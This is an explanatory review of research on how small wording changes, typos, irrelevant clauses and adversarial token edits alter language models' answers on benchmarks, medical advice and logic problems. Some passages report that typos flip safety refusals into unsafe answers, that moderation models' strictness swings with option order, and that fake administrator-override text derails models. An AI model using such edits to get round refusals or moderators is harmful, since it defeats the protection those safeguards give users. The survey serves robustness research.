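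Similarly, word-level changes cut Llama-3.3-70B's HumanEval score from 47.56% to 1.83%. Models copied the prompt's broken words into their programs and produced lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which a computer can't run even though the intended logic is intact. This is a real failure for a programmer, but it is poor evidence about the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, padding reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 65.05% to 20.47% with no obvious corruption of the output, so that drop is harder to attribute to copied errors. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 4.5 points under the same padding, and augmentation raised its score by almost 12 points.

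Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by up to 3.23 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewording may make questions easier by standardising their language. The documentation for *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered texts, also describes free paraphrasing as a confounded test because it can improve accuracy. A model that loses little accuracy on machine-written paraphrases may therefore lose more when people phrase questions in their own ways.

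Combining changes can reduce accuracy far more than making a single change. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, some pairs of changes reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45%, and the size of the drop depended on which change came first.

These uneven effects make it harder to say which model is best. A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between two neighbouring models, and some models had similar scores to begin with. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, averaged 66.41% and 64.67% on the original questions. The average rank correlation between the old and new orders, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.63 for line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

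### Separating wording from difficulty

To calculate how much of the variance in correctness comes from wording and how much from difficulty, Romanou and colleagues use a standard result, the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a given question correctly in a given wording, and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the share of wordings in which it answers that question correctly, and m its accuracy over all questions and wordings. Each result's distance from the overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

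Y − m = (p − m) + (Y − p)

To get the variance, square both sides and average over every question and wording. The square on the right produces a cross term, 2(p − m)(Y − p), which averages to zero because the values of Y − p cancel out within each question. What remains is:

total variance = average of (p − m)² + average of (Y − p)²

The first term comes from difficulty and the second from wording. Within one question, the second term equals p(1 − p), since Y is always 0 or 1. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

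Suppose a model answers question A correctly in all four wordings and question B in two of the four. Its overall accuracy is 6/8, or 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Its accuracy on the two questions is 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from 0.75, so difficulty accounts for 0.25² = 0.0625 of the variance. Wording contributes 0 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, an average of 0.125. The brittleness score is therefore 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

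In Brittlebench, wording accounts for roughly half the variance in results for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It accounts for over half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models have reached similar competence on these tests, so the differences in their results come mainly from sensitivity to wording. The share of variance due to wording also depends on the choice of perturbations, and harsher ones would raise it.

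These shares are upper bounds, because with one run per wording the second term also includes random variation. If the model had a 50% chance of getting B right on any run, whatever the wording, four runs would produce exactly two right answers 37.5% of the time, and the formula would then count all of the variation as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick the most probable token each time, but they acknowledge that some variation between runs may remain.

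### The small benefit of written reasoning

People often catch a misreading when they work through a problem, so a chain of thought might protect a model from typos. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, dropped stopwords and extra spaces. Without a chain of thought, these changes lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%. With one, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%. The loss shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38, or by about a seventh. (Both baselines are well above the 78.64% in the main test, partly because this comparison leaves out questions for which the software could not extract an answer.)

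The perturbations also affected the reasoning. Claude's chains of thought, graded by GPT-5, scored slightly lower on altered questions, and lower scores tended to go with wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues attacked a small model, most of the harm also came through corrupted reasoning.

Asking a model to repair a garbled instruction before following it may help more. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) found that this reduced the performance loss by 42–59%, though they tested two small models and used perturbations found by search.

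### Seven kinds of change at five severities

In an August 2026 study, Golsefid measured how accuracy falls as perturbations become more severe. Golsefid used a language model to write altered versions of 100 school arithmetic problems, with seven families of changes. Six leave the answer the same: paraphrase, noise such as misspellings, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, long but unnecessary background, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to decline or point out the difficulty. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 candidates, leaving 4,473.

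In five of the families, each problem has one of five severity levels, based on the share of the text's characters that changed. Golsefid's stability score is accuracy weighted by the same share, so heavily altered problems count for more. The table gives ordinary accuracy on the original problems and the stability score for each family that preserves the answer.

| Test | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
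|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Unnecessary background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |

Noise, formatting changes and paraphrasing hardly affected OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Microsoft's small open model Phi-4-mini did badly on noisy text but handled formatting changes.

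The stronger models look much more robust here than in Brittlebench, for several possible reasons. The problems are easy for them, and o4-mini reasons before it answers, whereas GPT-5 did very little reasoning in Brittlebench. Golsefid's checks also favour the models, because a noisy problem stayed in the test only if a language model judged that it still implied the original. This probably removed many of the texts that language models have the most trouble reading.

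Conflicting instructions ranged from a mild hint containing "perhaps" to text made to look like an administrator's override. Golsefid defines collapse as the first severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its baseline. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, GPT-4o mini at the second level and o4-mini and Gemini only at the fifth. Whether this counts as brittleness is debatable, because a person given a problem and then told to disregard it might also be unsure what to do.

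The models flagged missing information in 92–95% of unanswerable problems. When the premise was impossible, the three commercial models flagged it in only 7–8% of cases and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number instead. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, flagged it in 47%. Impossible premises make up the fifth level of this family. They account for much of the fall in o4-mini's overall accuracy from 98% on the original problems to 65% at that level, so we can infer little from it about sensitivity to wording.

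### Content moderation and refusals

Small changes can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, added typos to harmful requests or paraphrased them, then sent them to several open models. Responses changed both from refusals to unsafe answers and from unsafe answers to refusals, whereas attacks designed to get past safety training are meant to cause only the first change.

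Language models used as content moderators have a related weakness. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small models that had to choose between two lettered options, "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, Google's Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26% of acceptable items and missed 6% of those it should have flagged. With the letters swapped, it wrongly flagged only 4% but missed 46%. Rewording the policy barely changed its error rates. Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive to both changes. On another benchmark, it wrongly flagged 97% of acceptable items, but only 33% with the letters swapped and 49% with the policy reworded. A tendency to prefer one letter, whatever it stands for, could explain the effect of swapping. A company that tested Gemma with only the first arrangement could conclude that it was too strict, though the opposite arrangement would make it too lax.

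### Patients' messages to medical models

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studied how typos and style affect the medical advice that language models give. MIT News reports that Gourabathina was testing the effect of gender cues in patient notes and was surprised to find that formatting errors such as extra white space changed the models' responses. The study used posts from an online medical forum and synthetic cancer cases with patient summaries written by GPT-4. The team altered these texts in nine ways, including typos, extra white space, all lower case, hesitant language and "colorful" language full of exclamations and intensifiers. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, and recorded whether each response recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician, or receiving a test or other resource.

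Unlike Brittlebench, this study corrects for random variation. The team ran the unaltered messages through the models more than once, counted how often the recommendation changed, and compared that with how often it changed after an alteration. Typos changed advice about managing at home more often than rerunning the original did, by 7.0 percentage points. The difference was 6.4 points for white space, 12.9 for colourful language and 6.0 for simply putting everything in lower case.

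Overall accuracy on these messages, measured against clinicians' answers, stayed the same, so the changes in advice must have included roughly as many corrections as new errors. But errors that reduce care, such as telling someone who needs treatment to stay at home, can be more dangerous than errors that cause an unnecessary visit. When the question was whether to manage at home, typos increased care-reducing errors by 1.8 points and colourful language increased them by 5.9. Typos had no significant effect on such errors in the other two kinds of advice. Extra white space also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

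A second experiment used 1,333 clinical cases and asked for a diagnosis, either from a written case or after a simulated conversation with a patient. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. The other changes had similar effects. On written cases, swapping the patient's gender and putting the text in lower case each lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Part of the drop may come from something common to how the team prepared or scored the altered cases, since such different edits had nearly the same effect. The models are also old, and their error rates may not apply to current medical systems.

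### Are people brittle too?

Calling a model brittle for changing its answer assumes that a person would not do the same. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested that assumption on two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion it expresses. For each task they wrote a base instruction and nine variants. In some variants they misspelt or capitalised the answer labels or changed their order. In others they replaced the labels, added definitions, or asked for a confidence score. Ten people recruited online labelled each text under each instruction, and nobody saw more than one version of a task's instruction. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered each prompt 100 times per text.

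Li and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the answers under each variant with those under the base instruction. The divergence is zero when the labels appear in the same proportions in both sets of answers, and it grows as the proportions move apart. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure is probably noise rather than brittleness. Ten answers are a small sample, and two groups of ten people would give somewhat different answers even to identical instructions. The human figure also hardly changed from one variant to another, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.14 for the models.

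In chi-squared tests, which take account of the number of answers, the instruction significantly changed people's answers in 8 of 18 comparisons. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. People and models both responded strongly to new labels, such as a scale from 1 to 7 in place of five phrases from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Some of that shift is unavoidable, because answers on seven points can't have the same distribution as answers on five. Definitions and requests for a confidence score also changed people's ratings of offensiveness.

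Li and colleagues say the main difference is that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models, but their own tests only partly support this. Reversing the labels significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelt labels changed their choice of emotion, though not their ratings of offensiveness. An instruction to answer carefully affected people's choice of emotion much more than the models'. The statistical tests may also find differences too easily because they treat answers about different texts as independent. Each person labelled 20 texts, so one unusually strict rater could shift the results for all 20. Both tasks are also matters of opinion, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

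In one medical study, summarizing the cases affected people more than language models. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 versions of clinical cases to 36 medical students and four language models. When the students read a summary written by GPT-4 instead of the original case, they recommended managing the condition at home over 30% more often. The models' recommendations stayed much the same on average. The summaries may have omitted or understated symptoms, in which case the students were responding sensibly to a milder description. Different students read different versions, so some of the changes in individual cases reflect disagreement between readers.

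MedPerturb also concludes that changes of gender and style affect models more than people, but it bases this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to an original case reveals about the answer to its altered version. A model that never recommended managing at home would be perfectly consistent and still score zero, because its answers would have no variation to predict. The four models almost never recommended managing at home, so their low scores on that question are weak evidence that style changed their advice. The patient-message study counted changed recommendations directly, which is a better test of the models, but nobody gave the altered messages to clinicians to see whether their advice would change too.

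## Reasoning problems with changed names, numbers and irrelevant facts

Researchers can also change what a problem is about but keep its logical structure, so that the same steps solve every version. Some of these changes alter the problem's meaning, since new numbers usually change the correct answer. A program that computes x × y − z works for any three numbers, whether they count seedlings or tulips. Similarly, consistent renaming never makes a valid argument invalid in classical logic. Tests with varied content measure how closely language models match this behavior.

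### A school problem as a template

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates. They marked the names and numbers in each problem as variables, gave each variable a range of values, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring divisions to give whole numbers. A program then drew 50 sets of values for each template, producing 5,000 problems.

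An invented template might read "[Name] buys x trays of y [plants] and gives z of them to a neighbour. How many are left?" The answer is x × y − z, provided z is smaller than x × y. The table shows three instances, then repeats the first with an irrelevant clause added.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 4 trays of 6 seedlings and gives 5 of them to a neighbour. How many are left? | 19 |
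| New names | Tomas buys 4 trays of 6 tulips and gives 5 of them to a neighbour. How many are left? | 19 |
| New numbers | Maya buys 7 trays of 8 seedlings and gives 9 of them to a neighbour. How many are left? | 47 |
| Irrelevant clause | Maya buys 4 trays of 6 seedlings, 3 of which are a little short, and gives 5 of them to a neighbour. How many are left? | 19 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and having it write out a chain of thought. When only the names changed, scores stayed close to those on the original problems. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them further. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the models.

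| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered these models' scores by at most 8 points, while the irrelevant clauses lowered them by between 19 and 67. The two results need to be considered separately because the main objection to each is different.

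### The small drops and statistical noise

In the full results, 22 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 scores on new versions differed from the original score, which they treated as fixed even though it comes from only 100 problems. If a model would solve 80% of such problems in the long run, its score on 100 of them has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so a score from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable.

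Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). When they allowed for chance in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful, because Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, which looks like a copying error. Ivanova and colleagues also compared the two sets of scores across seven models, one from each family. The p-value was 0.047 when they used the largest model in each family and 0.078 when they used the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

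Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty, since 50 versions of one problem are not independent. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models, compared with about one expected by chance. The other 12 may still have got slightly worse, because a drop of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original problems.

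The new versions also contain larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original total was 62 toys and the new totals run from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that if Phi-3.5-mini always chose the correct operations, it would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's overall decline of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

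Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were unimportant. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9B-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At those rates, all the calculations in a four-calculation problem would be correct 95.7% and 93.4% of the time. Arithmetic errors could therefore explain about 2 points of a decline of nearly 8 points. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, the change stopped being significant in four of their eight models, but Gemma-2-9B was among the models that large numbers affected little or not at all. They could suggest only that Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, were repeating patterns from their training data.

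### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that irrelevant clauses had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of all 25 models. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell furthest, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on problems with these clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five from the total. In another, Liam must pay for school supplies at current prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, so it calculated last year's bill instead of this year's.

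Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. This hardly changed the scores of the models in their main comparison, although some weaker models improved a great deal.

A possible defence of the models is that readers expect every fact in a school problem to matter. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small might mean that they don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its irrelevant-clause problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new clause for each of 945 problems. With all the clauses, accuracy dropped almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points,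 and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the replication used the version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* appeared. That version lost about 32 points on Apple's clauses and at most 2 on the audited ones, so the choice of clauses must account for the difference. Some of the rejected clauses change the answer, such as one that reclassifies three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers. But the audit also rejected a remark that an item had cost less last month, which most people would ignore when asked about today's price. A filter this strict may remove good distractors along with ambiguous ones, and GPT-5.5 may approve the clauses that language models most easily ignore.

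The audit's result doesn't depend entirely on one judge. Claude Opus accepted 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drops on that larger set were also indistinguishable from zero. The audit could still have missed small effects, because 117 problems give a margin of error of about 4 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. In Golsefid's tests, too, irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, though they hurt the older GPT-4o mini.

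Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the errors that Mirzadeh and colleagues quote. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, and the question in Liam's problem is what he should pay now. The 2024 models did make real mistakes with irrelevant facts, but the published scores overstate how often. Nobody can calculate by how much without the clauses that Apple added to the problems.

### Counting cities and counting chemicals

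A wrong answer to a word problem might come from an error in reading, planning or arithmetic. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) reduced the task to counting the items in a list. The lists contained addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis, separated by vertical bars, with no duplicates and no items to exclude. The team measured the gap between each model's accuracy on its best and worst categories.

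The gap between a model's best and worst categories was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The abstract's figure of over 40% describes only one of the four models. The smaller gaps may be due to chance. All the reported gaps are multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists per category. If a model were right half the time on every category, its best and worst scores across six categories would differ by about 14 points on average. The gaps for o3 and Claude are too large to dismiss as chance.

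The one-line Python program `len(text.split("|"))` does the same job. It cuts the text at each vertical bar and counts the pieces without using their meaning, so three cities and three chemicals both give 3. It can still fail, for instance if an address contains a vertical bar, but anyone who reads the code can predict that failure.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Naming the separator in the prompt or wrapping each item in tags made little difference, except that the tags shrank DeepSeek V3's gap to 2.5 points. Most models added such tags themselves much more reliably than they counted, so they could evidently tell where each item began and ended. Scrambling the tokens inside each item also changed accuracy, even though the number of items stayed the same.

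The control for text length is less convincing. An address uses more tokens than a city, so the team also compared lists with equal numbers of tokens, and every model's gap then exceeded 25 points. But lists with equal token counts contain fewer addresses than cities, and lists with more items are presumably harder to count. The item count and the token count can't both be equal across categories, so length may account for part of the gap in either version of the test.

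The gap for o3 grew as its reasoning effort increased, while its accuracy barely changed. Three of the models counted more accurately when they could run Python, but their gaps widened. Python counts any list correctly, but the model still has to write the program, supply the list and report the result, and the content of the list could interfere with any of these steps. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models only approximate algorithms, and that how well they do so depends on the input. The evidence on counting supports this conclusion for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

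### Satisfiability problems with checkable solutions

A model might guess the single answer to a counting problem correctly. Guessing is easier to detect in a satisfiability problem, which asks whether each variable can be set to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold, because a model that answers yes can be asked for the values. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest interesting version, 2-SAT, in which each condition, or clause, offers at most two alternatives.

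One of their templates turns variables into people on a blue or a red team. An invented example has four clauses:

1. Ann is red or Bob is blue.
2. Bob is red or Ann is red.
3. Ann is blue or Cass is blue.
4. Cass is red or Ann is blue.

If Ann is blue, clause 1 makes Bob blue, and clause 2 then makes Ann red, which is a contradiction. If Ann is red, clause 3 makes Cass blue, and clause 4 then makes Ann blue, which is also a contradiction. So the problem has no solution. Without clause 4 it has one, with Ann red, Cass blue and Bob on either team. An exact algorithm generalises this argument. It treats "p or q" as two implications, "if not p, then q" and "if not q, then p", and checks whether a chain of implications leads from any variable to its opposite and back. Renaming people or reordering clauses does not change its result.

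Es-sebbani and colleagues generated several families of problems with adjustable structure. For solvable problems, they recorded how often the verdict was correct and how often the solution was valid, with a program checking each solution against every clause. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 60 prompts, which present ten formulas in six wordings each. The solvable problems come from a family that joins two easy groups of clauses with a single linking clause.

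| Model | Unsolvable, 10 clauses: verdict | Unsolvable, 100 clauses: verdict | Solvable, 100 clauses: verdict | Solvable, 100 clauses: valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.7 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| OLMo 32B | 95.0 | 51.7 | 88.3 | 1.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83.3 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 75.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 96.7 | 45.0 | 83.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 98.3 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 23.3 |
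| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 53.3 |

Llama labeled every solvable problem as solvable, but this means very little because it also labeled 88.3% of the unsolvable ones as solvable. The other models did much better on short problems, but even GPT-OSS-120B found a valid solution to only about half of the long problems it correctly labeled as solvable.

A model can get most of a problem right and still score low for solutions. In another family of problems, the share of valid solutions fell almost to zero for most models at 50 clauses, and the best two managed 8.3%. Those problems contain about 25 variables whose values depend on others, and one mistake makes the whole solution invalid. A model that got each of these variables right 90% of the time, independently, would produce a valid solution only 7% of the time. Es-sebbani and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it exceeded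 the length limit, which happened often with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, so its zeros are partly due to long answers.

The changes that left the logic intact are better evidence of brittleness. Shuffling the clauses significantly changed performance in every family, improving it in one. Adding clauses about unrelated variables hurt performance on solvable problems. Scores were similar across the six fixed templates, whose subjects included teams and door locks. But when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. An automatic check had confirmed that most of these paragraphs still expressed the right clause. The models apparently had more trouble extracting the logic from a story than from a formulaic sentence. An exact solver avoids this difficulty only if someone else translates the story into logic first.

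### Corrupted reasoning steps

Changes can also appear partway through a solution. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to GSM8K problems, either correct or altered, and asked them to finish. They tested five alterations on 100 problems each. Their robustness score is accuracy after altered steps divided by accuracy after correct ones. The last column of the table shows how much this score rose, on average, for each tenfold increase in model size.

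| Alteration | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) | Gain in robustness per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) | 0.194 |
| A change of units | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) | 0.065 |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.026 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) | 0.031 |
| Superfluous remarks | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) | 0.006 |

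Larger models lost far less accuracy than small ones when the given steps contained wrong calculations. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39% and GPT-4o mini from 98% to 73%, while Qwen3 235B lost 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. GPT-5.2 lost 7, so size doesn't fully explain the results, though differences of a few points on 100 problems could be chance. The sizes of the closed models are outside estimates, so the trend is approximate. In one example, the given steps put 42 + 14 at 54, and GPT-4o mini halved that to get 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar error in another problem a typo and recalculated.

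A symbolic system could fail here as well. A forward-chaining engine with a false fact in its knowledge base will derive false conclusions from it, even if its rules are sound. A proof checker would reject the line 42 + 14 = 54 before any later step could use it. Small language models behave more like the engine, while larger ones do some checking.

Two of the other results are hard to interpret. Changing the units, which turns 240 minutes into 14,400 seconds, leaves the reasoning correct. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many questions never state which unit the answer should use, so some answers marked wrong may be right. Adding superfluous remarks barely lowered scores, but that test kept the correct solution in the text, and the published example includes the final answer. Ministral 3B scored 99% on the unaltered version of that test and only 78–86% on the unaltered versions of the others,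 which suggests that the solution text helped it considerably. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that models can ignore irrelevant material.

### Pattern matching or reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from their results that language models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, so repeating a memorised solution doesn't count.

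They concede that their small drops are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it again when only the names change, and that someone who doesn't will fail again. But Gemma2-9B failed on some renamed versions of problems it had solved in their original form.

The objection about noise doesn't refute that result. Ivanova and colleagues treat each answer as a matter of chance, but in their model the chance comes from which names and numbers the program draws. Mirzadeh and colleagues set Gemma to choose the most probable token every time, so the same text should produce the same answer, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Maya's problem and Tomas's use the same numbers, so if Gemma solves the first and fails the second, the new words caused the failure,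 not the arithmetic. The statistical critique shows that average accuracy hardly changed for most models, but not that each model's answers were independent of the names.

But sensitivity to names doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning, and the causes seem to differ between models. Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples to find what each of their eight models struggled with. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to Python, so it had presumably been choosing the right operations. Gemma-2B's disappeared when the examples listed the given quantities under a heading, which suggests it had been losing track of which number belonged to which object. These diagnoses are tentative, and all the models are small and old.

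Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied the number of clauses that do matter to the answer. Gemma2-9B-it scored 84.4% with one clause removed, 79.1% on the standard problems, 68.1% with one clause added and 41.8% with two. They take this accelerating decline as a sign of pattern matching. Ivanova and colleagues reply that more clauses mean more calculations, and so more chances for error. But if every step carried the same risk, each added step would remove the same fraction of the remaining correct answers, and here the fraction grew with each clause, from 6% to 14% to 39%. A constant risk per step could explain this only if the later clauses each added several steps, which is possible, since Mirzadeh and colleagues did not keep the number of steps per clause fixed. Stronger models didn't show the same decline. GPT-4o still scored 88.0% with two clauses added, and o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly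 above its 92.7% on the standard problems.

Another reply is that people make mistakes too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept this, but expect such mistakes to be very rare when someone solves a grade-school problem on paper. None of the teams tested people on their altered problems, so the best available comparison comes from Jia and Liang's reading test. In that test, one added distractor lowered human readers' scores by about 3 points, roughly a tenth of the drop for one of the stronger models of 2017. On the audited clauses of 2026, the scores of GPT-4o and the two Claude models fell no more than those human readers' scores did, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

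## Proposed causes and the experiments that test them

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a small edit can change a neural network's answer. Most of the early proposals came from work on image classifiers, and some apply to text better than others. An explanation for language models has to cover both why edits found by search do much more damage than random ones and why random typos still do some damage. A mechanism that explains the first may not explain the second.

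### Many small effects that add up

A network can be vulnerable simply because it has many inputs. Consider a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector x holds the inputs and the vector w holds the weights, the score is w·x. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each input by at most ε. Raising an input increases the score if its weight is positive, and lowering it increases the score if its weight is negative. The attacker therefore does best by adding ε sign(w), where sign(w) is a list of +1s and −1s that match the signs of the weights. Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight:

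w·(x + ε sign(w)) = w·x + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|) = w·x + ε‖w‖₁

‖w‖₁ is the sum in brackets. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each input moves the score by only 0.001, but together they move it by 1.0.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can move it about 32 times as far with changes of the same size. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) describes a proof that this advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs for some simple classifiers. The advantage also fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that barely visible attacks ruined a digit classifier's accuracy, while stronger random noise caused no errors.

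*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a weighted sum of their inputs. If so, an attacker should be able to fool a network with one step along the sign of the loss gradient, without a long search. In the paper's test, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

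*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a stricter version of the claim, that a network is exactly linear between an image and its adversarial version, and found it false. The two images lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. But a function with many slight bends can still rise steadily, and as Bastounis and colleagues point out, any smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance. The result rules out exact linearity but doesn't show that small effects don't add up.

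The survey also gives a geometric argument that applies to any accurate classifier. The argument uses points picked at random on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where a point's class depends on which side of the equator it is on. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so its squared height above the equator averages 1/n. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of the points lie within 0.1 of the equator, and a small push can move almost any of them across. However, a point that crosses the equator changes class, so the classifier is right to change its answer. The argument also assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, which isn't true of real photographs.

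Language models respond almost linearly to tiny changes in their vectors. *Chaos in reason* (2026) shifted a token's vector slightly and followed the disturbance through the layers. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank near the end. Its size at each layer was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original shift.

But editing text can't change a vector by a tiny amount, since swapping one token for another moves the vector a long way. HotFlip's formula applies the same dot product to that large change, and *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) indicates how well this works. The experiment replaced up to 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages to make the text as improbable as possible to GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. It measured this by negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model assigns the text a lower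 probability.

| Replacement tokens | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 3.9 |
| Random tokens | 8.5 |
| The gradient's top choice at each position | 8.9 |
| The best of the gradient's top 50 choices | 11.0 |

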